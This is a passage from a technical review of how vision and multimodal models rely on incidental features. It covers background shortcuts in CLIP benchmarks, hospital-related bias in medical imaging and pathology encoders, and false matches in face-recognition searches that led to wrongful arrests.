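However, the method can miss errors in which the background decides between two classes with close scores. Suppose an animal adds 10 points to the scores for both "cheetah" and "jaguar", and grassland adds 1 point to "cheetah". If the animal is a jaguar, the model wrongly predicts "cheetah" because of the grass. But the animal supplied 10 of the 11 points for "cheetah", so the method would not attribute the error to the background. Many confusions between similar classes could arise this way. Agarwal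 and colleagues show convincingly that accuracy alone cannot diagnose background reliance, but their low percentages don't show that such reliance is rare.

The COVAR benchmark was built to vary one thing at a time. It starts from 50 ImageNet photos in each of 33 classes. An image-editing model placed the object from each photo in 20 backgrounds, and the object's size, viewpoint, position or orientation was then changed, producing 396,000 images in all. For one CLIP model, new backgrounds lowered accuracy by an average of 24 points, with almost no loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others. The editing itself may have caused part of the loss, because there is no control in which an edited object keeps a suitable background.

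Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP-type models. They report background-driven errors as a share of all errors, but that share can rise just because other errors become rarer. For six of the models, the table shows background-driven errors converted to a share of all images.

| Model | Training data | New backgrounds: accuracy | New backgrounds: background errors | Object also resized: accuracy | Object also resized: background errors |
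|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 6.8% | 30.1% | 24.8% |
| H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 6.5% | 31.0% | 23.3% |
| bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 6.8% | 33.5% | 21.7% |
| L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 5.9% | 32.6% | 20.4% |
| L/14 | DFN-2B | 59.1% | 6.4% | 31.1% | 20.4% |
| L/14 | OpenAI's | 56.5% | 7.4% | 28.3% | 21.6% |

With the object at its original size, a larger encoder made as many background errors as a smaller one. When the object was also resized, using a larger encoder and using filtered data each helped a little. Shrinking an object leaves fewer patches that show it, which fits the finding that the area a feature covers affects how much influence it has in supervised networks. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much as resizing did, but caused far fewer background errors.

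Agarwal and colleagues stress the value of curated data, but the differences in the table are only a few points. The newer SigLIP2 models did no better by this measure. The background drove 20% to 36% of their errors on new backgrounds, compared with 16.5% for the one older SigLIP model tested.

### Finding associations that nobody listed

All these benchmarks test only incidental features that someone already suspected. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require a list of suspected features. One model captions every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the objects and attributes that the captions mention, such as "tie" or "smiling". The vision-language model under test then ranks the images by similarity to a query. If 30% of all captions mention smiling but 45% of the captions for the top-ranked images mention it, the method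 reports an association between the query and smiling.

The captions will contain mistakes, but the paper proves that these need not reverse the result. Let α be the chance that the caption mentions a feature that is present, and β the chance that it mentions one that is absent. On average,

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference,

so the direction is right as long as α exceeds β. For example, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 percentage points appears as 14.

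The proof assumes that α and β are the same for the top-ranked images as for the rest. This may be false because the captioning model could have learned the same associations as the model under test. If the captioning model mentioned smiles more readily in pictures that the tested model ranks highly, it could create a difference where none exists. Parent and colleagues obtained similar results with three captioning models, which is reassuring but does not rule out an error that all three share.

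They tried the method on a collection of face photos with the query "person". One encoder, AIMv2, ranked some faces above others even though every image showed a person. Mentions of Asian women were 18.7 points more frequent among its top results than in the whole collection, and mentions of smiling were 12.3 points more frequent. The researchers then checked 15 associations from several encoders on a second set of faces. Fourteen had the same direction, though some almost vanished, including one with shirts that fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

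In another test, they used a CLIP model's similarity scores for 16 of the discovered features to predict which images were in the top 5% for a query. The average AUROC was 0.93, so a random top image outscored a random other image 93% of the time. This shows that the features are closely linked to the query, but not that they are incidental. For instance, a search for jewellery should favour rings. Parent and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to decide which associations matter.

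### Tests of chat models

Chat models that accept images can reason about a picture before they answer, so results for CLIP may not apply to them. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT4 and LLaVA-1.5, on CounterAnimal. Their accuracy was only 8 to 10 points lower on the hard photos than on the easy ones, but they recognised fewer than half of the easy ones.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 models, including LLaVA-1.5 and many newer ones. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out errors that an incidental feature seemed to have caused, such as answering that it is raining because someone holds an umbrella in sunshine. For each remaining question, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, then kept the 124 questions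 on which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the feature. Guessing would give 40.7% accuracy.

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
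| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |

The larger Llama model did better on ordinary questions and worse on the selected ones, although the 6-point difference on the original images could be due to chance. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, did best on the generated images but still got about half of them wrong.

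The original images exaggerate the problem because Yang and colleagues selected ones that GPT-4o got wrong, and a question that misleads one model may be hard for others for unrelated reasons. The ordinary questions are a poor control because they involve different images and tasks. The generated images without the misleading feature would be a much better control, but they were used to select the questions and left out of the main comparison.

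Some errors seem to come from how a model uses the visual information it has. When the researchers told GPT-4o to find and disregard misleading features, its accuracy on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only 2 points. Its image encoder must therefore have passed on enough information to answer many of the questions GPT-4o had missed.

Further training on generated examples had a larger effect. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on questions with misleading features that were not in its training examples, but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. The obvious answer was always wrong in the training examples, so the model may have partly learned to distrust obvious answers. Training on a mixture of misleading and ordinary examples gave 64.8% on the misleading questions and 74.5% on the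 ordinary ones.

The models tested in SpuriVerse date from mid-2025 or earlier. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) covers newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it tests for weaknesses in general, so a wrong answer does not necessarily involve an incidental feature. The newest chat models therefore appear not to have been tested for reliance on incidental features. Their higher scores on general benchmarks cannot substitute for such a test, because ImageNet accuracy predicted robustness poorly among the 194 vision-language models.

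## What goes wrong in medical diagnosis?

The hospital that made a medical image is one of the most troublesome incidental features. Hospitals use different machines, dyes and labels and treat different patients, so a network that recognises the hospital can often guess the diagnosis without finding any sign of disease. These guesses fail at a hospital with other equipment or other patients. In most of the early cases, supervised classifiers learned these shortcuts. In encoders for images of tissue samples, the hospital also distorts the similarity scores.

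### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals. They had 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a group of hospitals in Indiana. Labels taken from radiologists' reports marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

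The table gives each network's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

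Within each hospital, the network trained on both hospitals' data did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone, so the 0.931 does not reflect a large improvement from pooling the data.

The score is high because the test set mixes images from both hospitals. Given the pneumonia rates above, about 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs that the AUC counts, therefore, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from the NIH, so a network can order the pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. A network that always ranked Mount Sinai images above NIH ones, and did as well within each hospital as the table shows, would have an AUC of 0.93. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave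 an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained to identify the hospital each image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Radiographers place a metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and its style identifies the hospital, but covering the marker would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

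The problem can also occur when a network is trained and tested at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

To test whether differences in pneumonia rates cause the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

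| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When disease rates were equal across the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the training hospitals.

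The evidence that it also did worse in Indiana is weaker. The Indiana images included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the true value behind the 0.641 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.73. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana. In that experiment, the shortcut seems to have inflated the reported accuracy more than it harmed the network's performance. An inflated figure can still mislead a doctor deciding whether to trust the network.

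### COVID-19 and skin cancer

Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positives came from a collection of 408 images that others had gathered on GitHub, largely from figures in scientific papers, and their negatives came from the NIH.

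The networks did well on new images from these two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the others, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues found the same problem in simpler networks. They also found it when they tested only on positives in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so the drop did not come from patients whose lungs looked normal. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) also reports high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones.

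DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers that show left and right between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds as much, and only four raised them as much. Since this was one pair of images, the size of the effect may not be typical. The PubMedCLIP study of COVID-19 did not include a direct test of this kind.

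The networks had probably learned something about the disease as well. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive. It clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does, but also often altered the markers and the edges of the image.

Incidental features caused false alarms in a commercial product too. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues took a melanoma-detection network already on sale in Europe and tested it on images of 107 benign moles with and without such marks. It correctly classified 84.1% of the unmarked moles as benign but only 45.8% of the marked ones, so the ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. Cropping the ink out of the images raised the share classified correctly to 97.2%. Because the moles were the same each time, this test isolates the effect of an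 incidental feature better than a comparison between hospitals does.

### Predicting beer from a knee X-ray

A network can also predict labels that have no medical connection to the image. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether the patients avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 images, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

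Hill and colleagues say that the results were not due to chance, but also that the networks did not uncover a hidden truth about beer or beans in the knee. Both can be true if the images contain information about something else that is linked to diet. Suppose half the patients attended one clinic, where 63% avoided beans, and half attended another, where 37% did. A network that recognised the clinic and used no other information would have an AUC of 0.63. Real images may also contain clues to the patient's age and sex, and a network can combine several weak clues to make a stronger prediction.

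Removing the clues one at a time may not help much. Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, says the researchers' attempts to eliminate these biases were only marginally successful because the networks learned other hidden patterns. One network could learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

The result of Hill and colleagues suggests that a network can predict a label whenever the label is linked to who the patient is, or to where, when or how someone took the image. The ugly duckling theorem counts any grouping of patients as a property, but a network can only predict a property for new patients if that property carries over to them. If Hill and colleagues had assigned the labels by tossing a coin, the AUC on new patients would have been about 0.5. Many medical labels, including most diagnoses, are linked to the patient or the imaging in one of these ways, so a modest AUC on new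 patients from the same source is weak evidence that an image contains signs of the disease.

### Whose tissue is the nearest neighbour?

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained and scanned. The scans are so large that software cuts them into small tiles, and an encoder turns each tile into an embedding. Developers train these encoders, often called pathology foundation models, on millions or billions of tiles, mostly with methods that match altered views of the same tile. Both views come from the same laboratory and scanner, so training can reward the encoder for recording the stain along with the tissue.

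The robustness index measures whether tiles are close together because they share biology or because they come from the same hospital. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) introduced it in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. For every tile, they found the 50 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and calculated

index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital),

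with both counts added up over all tiles. An index above 1 means that biology dominates. The test used 2,000 tiles of five cancer types from five medical centres.

Of ten encoders, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI scored 0.88, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the original Phikon's 0.84. This affected diagnoses. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, de Jong and colleagues checked which hospitals the misleading neighbours came from. If the hospital had no effect on the encoding, a fifth of them would come from the same hospital as the tile. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

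Later papers often put the index on another scale. Meseguer, del Amorr and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, still use a ratio. PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 medical centres according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), counts only the neighbours that match in exactly one respect:

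index = (same biology, other hospital) / (same biology, other hospital + other biology, same hospital).

This version runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 means that biology and hospital have equal influence. Suppose that, of 50 neighbours, 20 match in both biology and hospital, 10 only in biology, 15 only in hospital and 5 in neither. The first formula gives 30/35, or 0.86, and the second gives 10/25, or 0.40. Phikon's index of 0.84 in 2025 was therefore poor under the first formula, but the same score would be good on PathoROB. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues, who developed PathoROB, found scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for 20 encoders.

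### The margin of a single sample

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out a weakness in the second formula. It ignores neighbours that match a tile in both respects, and a tile's nearest neighbours usually do. On one dataset, 54% to 90% of tiles, depending on the encoder, had no informative neighbour among their nearest 11, so they did not count towards the index.

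Grisi and colleagues therefore search outwards from each tile until they have found the five nearest tiles of each informative kind. Distance here means 1 minus the cosine similarity. If d₁ is the average distance to the five tiles with the same biology from another hospital, and d₂ is the average distance to the five with different biology from the same hospital, the tile's margin is

(d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁).

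Take a tumour tile from hospital A. Its five nearest tumour tiles from hospital B have cosines of 0.74, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66, which average 0.70, so d₁ is 0.30. Its five nearest normal tiles from hospital A have cosines of 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, so d₂ is 0.20. The margin is

(0.20 − 0.30) / (0.20 + 0.30) = −0.20.

The margin is negative because the tumour is closer to healthy tissue from its own hospital than to tumours from other hospitals. If the two distances were swapped, the margin would be +0.20, and the wrong matches would be 1.5 times as far away as the right ones.

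A uniform cone effect cannot produce this result. In the earlier model of a shared direction with weight m, a cosine equals m + (1 − m)c, so the distance is (1 − m)(1 − c). Because every distance contains the factor (1 − m), it cancels out of the margin. A negative margin therefore comes from what the encoder records about the tissue and the hospital, and how strongly it weights each.

### Twenty encoders on the same tissue

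Grisi and colleagues applied the margin to 20 pathology encoders. Their main dataset, Camelyon, has 20,400 tiles of lymph-node tissue from two Dutch hospitals, with equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles from each. They did not count tiles from the same slide as neighbours, since these could be nearly identical.

For every encoder, a tile's neighbours revealed both facts about it. A vote among them identified tumours with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99 and the hospital with 0.91 to 1.00. These seven encoders cover the range of results:

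| Encoder | Tumour accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Index (0 to 1) | Median margin | Tiles not closer to matching biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.983 | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.662 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
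| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |

Thirteen of the 20 encoders had a positive median, meaning they placed the typical tile nearer to matching tissue from the other hospital than to non-matching tissue from its own. The other seven did the reverse. Even the best encoder placed almost one tile in ten at least as near to the non-matching tissue as to the matching tissue.

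CONCH and Hibou-L identified tumours equally well, yet they are at opposite ends of the margin scale. Tumour accuracy on data from these hospitals is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the tissue affects an encoder's representations compared with the hospital. Excessive invariance cannot be the main problem, because Hibou-L kept enough information to recognise 97% of tumours. However, the hospital had more influence than the tissue on which tiles were close together.

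Training on tissue images did not guarantee a better balance. Grisi and colleagues included DINOv2-B, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, for comparison. Its median margin of 0.05 was higher than those of 11 of the pathology encoders, although it was slightly worse than all of them at identifying tumours.

Camelyon was the hardest of the three tile datasets. Only one encoder had a negative median margin on a set with four cancer types, and none did on a set of oesophageal tissue. The encoders ranked similarly on all three datasets, with rank correlations of about 0.9. In every dataset, the worst tenth of tiles for each encoder had a negative average margin.

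Encoders that represent a whole slide had the same problem. On 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, only one of four such encoders had a positive median. On a larger set of biopsies, labelled with six grades instead of "benign" and "cancer", all four medians were negative. Differences between hospitals may more easily obscure finer distinctions in the tissue, though the two sets also differed in other ways. Further training can improve an encoder's balance, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports a higher index for every encoder tested.

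### When does recording the hospital cause errors?

An encoder can represent which hospital an image came from without causing errors if each hospital supplies examples of every diagnosis. This is how Hibou-L reached 97% accuracy on Camelyon. A tumour tile from hospital A lay close to other tiles from hospital A, but many of those also showed tumours, and the nearest ones usually did.

Suppose hospital A had contributed only normal tiles to the collection. A new tumour tile from hospital A could then match either a tumour from hospital B or normal tissue from its own hospital, and the margin compares the distances to these two. With Hibou-L, 99.3% of tiles would tend to match the wrong tissue, compared with 9.2% with GenBio-PathFM. These shares combine tumour and normal tiles, so the figure for tumours alone may differ. A hospital that joins a shared collection with only a few types of case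 could create this situation without anyone noticing.

A classifier trained on the embeddings can learn to give the hospital less weight, but how much less depends on how well the hospital predicts the diagnosis in the training data. By the log-odds calculation used for cows and camels, the hospital gets no weight if each hospital supplies half of the tumours and half of the normal tissue. If 95% of tumours come from hospital A and 95% of normal tissue comes from hospital B, the hospital's weight is 2.94. The tissue's weight is 3.48 if the encoder reveals tumours with 97% accuracy, so the hospital becomes the stronger cue once both hospital shares exceed 97%.

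Grisi and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on data in which the hospital and the diagnosis ranged from unrelated to perfectly aligned, while keeping the size of the training set and the number of examples from each hospital fixed. On balanced test data from the same hospitals, accuracy fell less for encoders with higher median margins, with rank correlations of 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on the other two datasets. The correlations were weaker on data from new hospitals, between 0.64 and 0.85, presumably because unfamiliar equipment caused other errors.

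The margin does not fully predict how much accuracy an encoder loses, however. Among the four whole-slide encoders, MOOZY lost the least accuracy on familiar hospitals, even though its median margin was slightly negative. Averaged over all degrees of alignment, it lost 6.5% of its above-chance accuracy, while Prov-GigaPath lost 24.5%.

A method that relies directly on similarity has less opportunity to give essential features more weight than incidental ones. Meseguer and colleagues compared two classifiers on 621 skin-tumour slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. One compared a slide's average embedding with the average for each tumour type. The other learned how much weight to give each tile and how to use the tiles' features, and it did better by an average of 11.9 percentage points across eight encoders. With the encoder GPFM, it reached 80.9% balanced accuracy, compared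 with 62.1% for the similarity method.

Encoders whose embeddings clustered more by hospital also tended to perform worse, and this tendency was slightly stronger with the similarity method. With only eight encoders, this evidence is no more than suggestive. The learned classifier could also ignore uninformative tiles, so its advantage cannot come entirely from giving less weight to hospital-related features.

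### Testing on outside data

A shortcut can raise a model's accuracy on data from familiar hospitals. Testing on data from other hospitals helps guard against this, but researchers often skip it. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (2026) reviewed models built mostly on the project that supplied the knee X-rays for the beer experiment. Nine of the studies, or 27%, tested their models on independent data, and eight of those used the same second dataset. Five other studies claimed external testing but used a held-out site from the original project, where the imaging protocol was the same. The models tested on independent data consistently had lower AUCs on that data.

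Regulators have begun to address the issue in general terms. In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published non-binding guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The forum calls for test data that are independent of the training data, and lists the patient, the site and the way the data were acquired as possible links between the two. By that standard, the mixed test set on which Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.931 would be inadequate, because it contained new patients but no new hospital. The US Food and Drug Administration also recommended independent test data in January 2025, in draft guidance on devices that use AI.

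Testing on data from other hospitals cannot reveal a shortcut that works at all of them. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. A network that relies on the tube could do well at every hospital but, as Zech and colleagues warn, miss emergency patients who have not been treated yet. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists chest tubes among the documented shortcuts in medical imaging.

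DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance at detecting COVID-19 in X-rays came from genuine signs of the disease. The networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, so even the performance they kept on those images may have come partly from such clues.

Tests aimed at a particular feature can catch some of these cases. A developer could report accuracy separately for collapsed lungs without a tube, or swap the markers on X-rays as DeGrave and colleagues did. Both require someone to suspect the feature first. A more general test is to hide the organ and see whether the network can still make the diagnosis. *Mask of Truth* (2025) did this with several kinds of medical image. It found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but accuracy alone did not reveal any in eye photographs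 used to detect glaucoma. It also cautions that maps of the image regions a network relies on can be misleading, because the network may use an incidental feature within the relevant region.

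## Why do face searches and other matching systems flag the wrong target?

A matching system can flag the wrong target even if its encoder has learned no shortcut. When it compares one input with millions of others, an unrelated one is likely to get a high score. Face recognition is the best-documented example, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests it and several people have sued over mistaken arrests.

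### Checking an identity and searching a gallery

A phone that unlocks for its owner's face makes a one-to-one comparison. It accepts the face if the similarity score with the stored photo exceeds a threshold. A police search is usually one-to-many, meaning the system compares a photo of an unknown person with a gallery of photos, such as mugshots.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes running a face search with either a threshold or a ranking. A high threshold suits automated uses such as boarding an aircraft, where staff seldom check the results. Police searches have historically returned a fixed number of top-ranked candidates, however low their scores. If the culprit is not in the gallery, a search set to return eight candidates still returns eight wrong ones. With this method, the false-positive rate, the share of searches for absent people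 that return at least one candidate, is 100%.

Police have a reason to search without a similarity threshold, because a threshold can exclude the right person as well as the wrong ones. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* gives results for the company's own algorithm on a gallery of 12 million mugshots. With a threshold that kept the false-positive rate at 0.3%, the algorithm missed 0.65% of the people in the gallery. Without a threshold, it ranked the wrong person first in only 0.13% of searches.

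### The arithmetic of a large gallery

Suppose that two photos of different people exceed the threshold once in a million comparisons. For a person who is not in a gallery of N photos, the expected number of false matches is N × (false-match rate). With ten million photos, that is ten. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − false-match rate)^N.

| Photos in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
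|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

A threshold that works well for unlocking phones can produce a false match in almost every search of a large gallery. Even if the system finds the culprit, about 10 other people also score above the threshold.

According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, most search algorithms compare the photo with each gallery entry in turn, so this formula can apply to them. A significant minority work differently, and some of these adjust their scores to keep the false-positive rate constant as the gallery grows.

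The average of ten false matches per search holds whether or not the comparisons are independent, but the 99.995% chance of at least one assumes they are. In practice they aren't, since someone who resembles a man in the gallery probably also resembles his brother. As an extreme example, suppose 1% of people have 1,000 lookalikes each in the gallery and everyone else has none. The average is still ten false matches per search, but 99% of people who aren't in the gallery produce none. An average false-match rate therefore understates the risk for anyone with relatives or lookalikes in the gallery. An identical twin can produce a false match even at a high threshold.

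Groups of people who resemble one another have a similar effect. NIST illustrates this with an invented gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which false matches occur only between people of the same sex. Two women falsely match at a rate of one in 100,000, and two men at a rate of one in ten million. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery therefore returns 0.2 false matches on average, and a search for an absent man returns 0.008. Although women make up only a fifth of the gallery, a search for an absent woman is more than 20 times as likely to return someone.

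### How accurate are the best algorithms?

The best algorithms make very few errors on good photographs. In NIST's test on 12 million mugshots, an algorithm from the French company Idemia matched 99.88% of faces correctly (Biometric Update, *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, February 2023). Neurotechnology's page gives the same miss rate, 0.12%, for the most accurate algorithm at a false-positive rate of 0.3%. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for one of NEC's algorithms. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had again achieved top performance in NIST's latest one-to-many benchmark.

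A false-positive rate of 0.3% is impressive for a gallery of this size. If the algorithm compares photos one at a time and the comparisons are independent, photos of two different people can score above the threshold only about once in four billion comparisons.

Even a low false alarm rate can be too high when almost no one the cameras scan is on the watchlist. If a stadium scans 20,000 visitors and 0.3% of them set off a false alarm, staff will have to deal with 60 false alarms. If two visitors are on the watchlist and the system finds both, only about one alarm in 31 is correct.

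NIST's results also apply to the algorithms that developers submit, which may be newer than those the police use. In a talk on NIST's evaluations, Patrick Grother, who works on the tests, lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk and shows one developer's error rate from 2017 to 2026.

### Pose, lighting and image quality

Pose, lighting and image quality are incidental features when the task is to identify a person. Differences in them can lower the similarity score between two photos of the same face, just as differences in the ground lowered the score between the two cows in the toy example. The right person may then score too low to be returned by a search with a threshold, or a stranger may rank first in a search that returns a fixed number of results.

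NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) attributed the remaining errors of good algorithms largely to ageing, injury and poor image quality. For at least 5% of images, the right person's score was low enough to look like a false match, so a human had to decide. Newer algorithms tolerate poor images better. Lighting and pose can also affect some people more than others, because a camera may underexpose darker skin and a tall person may look down at the camera.

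The effect of image quality on false matches is less clear. NIST finds that false matches occur even with high-quality portraits, and that poor quality may widen or narrow the differences between groups, depending on the algorithm.

These tests do not show that scenery behind a face causes false matches, but another face in the picture can be a problem. When NIST (2021) removed unsuitable test images, including profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the person, every algorithm's miss rate fell.

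### Who draws false matches?

False-positive rates differ much more between demographic groups than miss rates do. In NIST's 2025 slides, false positives are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for old and very young people, though there are exceptions. NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and searched a gallery of about 350,000 people.

For one algorithm, the false-positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women. The gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gave them more chances of a false match, but adjusting for this still leaves a rate about 60 times as high. Another algorithm in the slides kept its false-positive rates within three times its rate for East European women. NIST (2019) had already found that the algorithms that treated groups most equally in one-to-many searches were also among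 the most accurate.

False match rates also vary widely between demographic groups in one-to-one comparisons. At the same threshold, one algorithm falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72.

For false-positive rates to differ between groups, pairs of strangers must score higher in some groups than in others. A uniform cone effect cannot explain this difference, because it would raise every group's scores equally. The encoder may place faces from some groups too close together, or it may ignore features that distinguish them, and we cannot tell which from error rates alone. NIST blames training data that lack diversity and training that does not aim for equal false-positive rates. It recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest rate, but this makes the system miss more true matches in every group.

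### What police did with the results

In November 2023, a man allegedly tried to lure a girl away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen. A face search system then listed Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, among the possible matches, according to the complaint in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. Police arrested him in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that Dillon had been at work.

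Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes evidence that investigators had but did not use. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, and a search of licence-plate readers had found no trace of Dillon's vehicles in the area. The suspect had also ordered his food ahead, but according to the lawsuit, police never asked McDonald's for the order or payment records.

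According to the lawsuit, the suspect's face in the photos was low-resolution, partly shadowed and turned at an angle. These conditions could have made the search less reliable, but nobody has shown that they caused this match. If the system was set to return a fixed number of candidates, it would have returned innocent people whenever the real suspect was missing from the gallery, even with a perfect photo.

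A police report gave the match as 93%. NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so the figure did not mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the suspect. Like the uncalibrated text scores described earlier, similarity scores depend on the scale the developer chose.

A face search using Clearview AI software led to Angela Lipps's arrest in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent nearly six months in jail. Bank records showed that she had been more than 1,200 miles from Fargo at the time of the fraud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. Her complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, alleges that a detective sought the arrest warrant without any evidence to corroborate the match.

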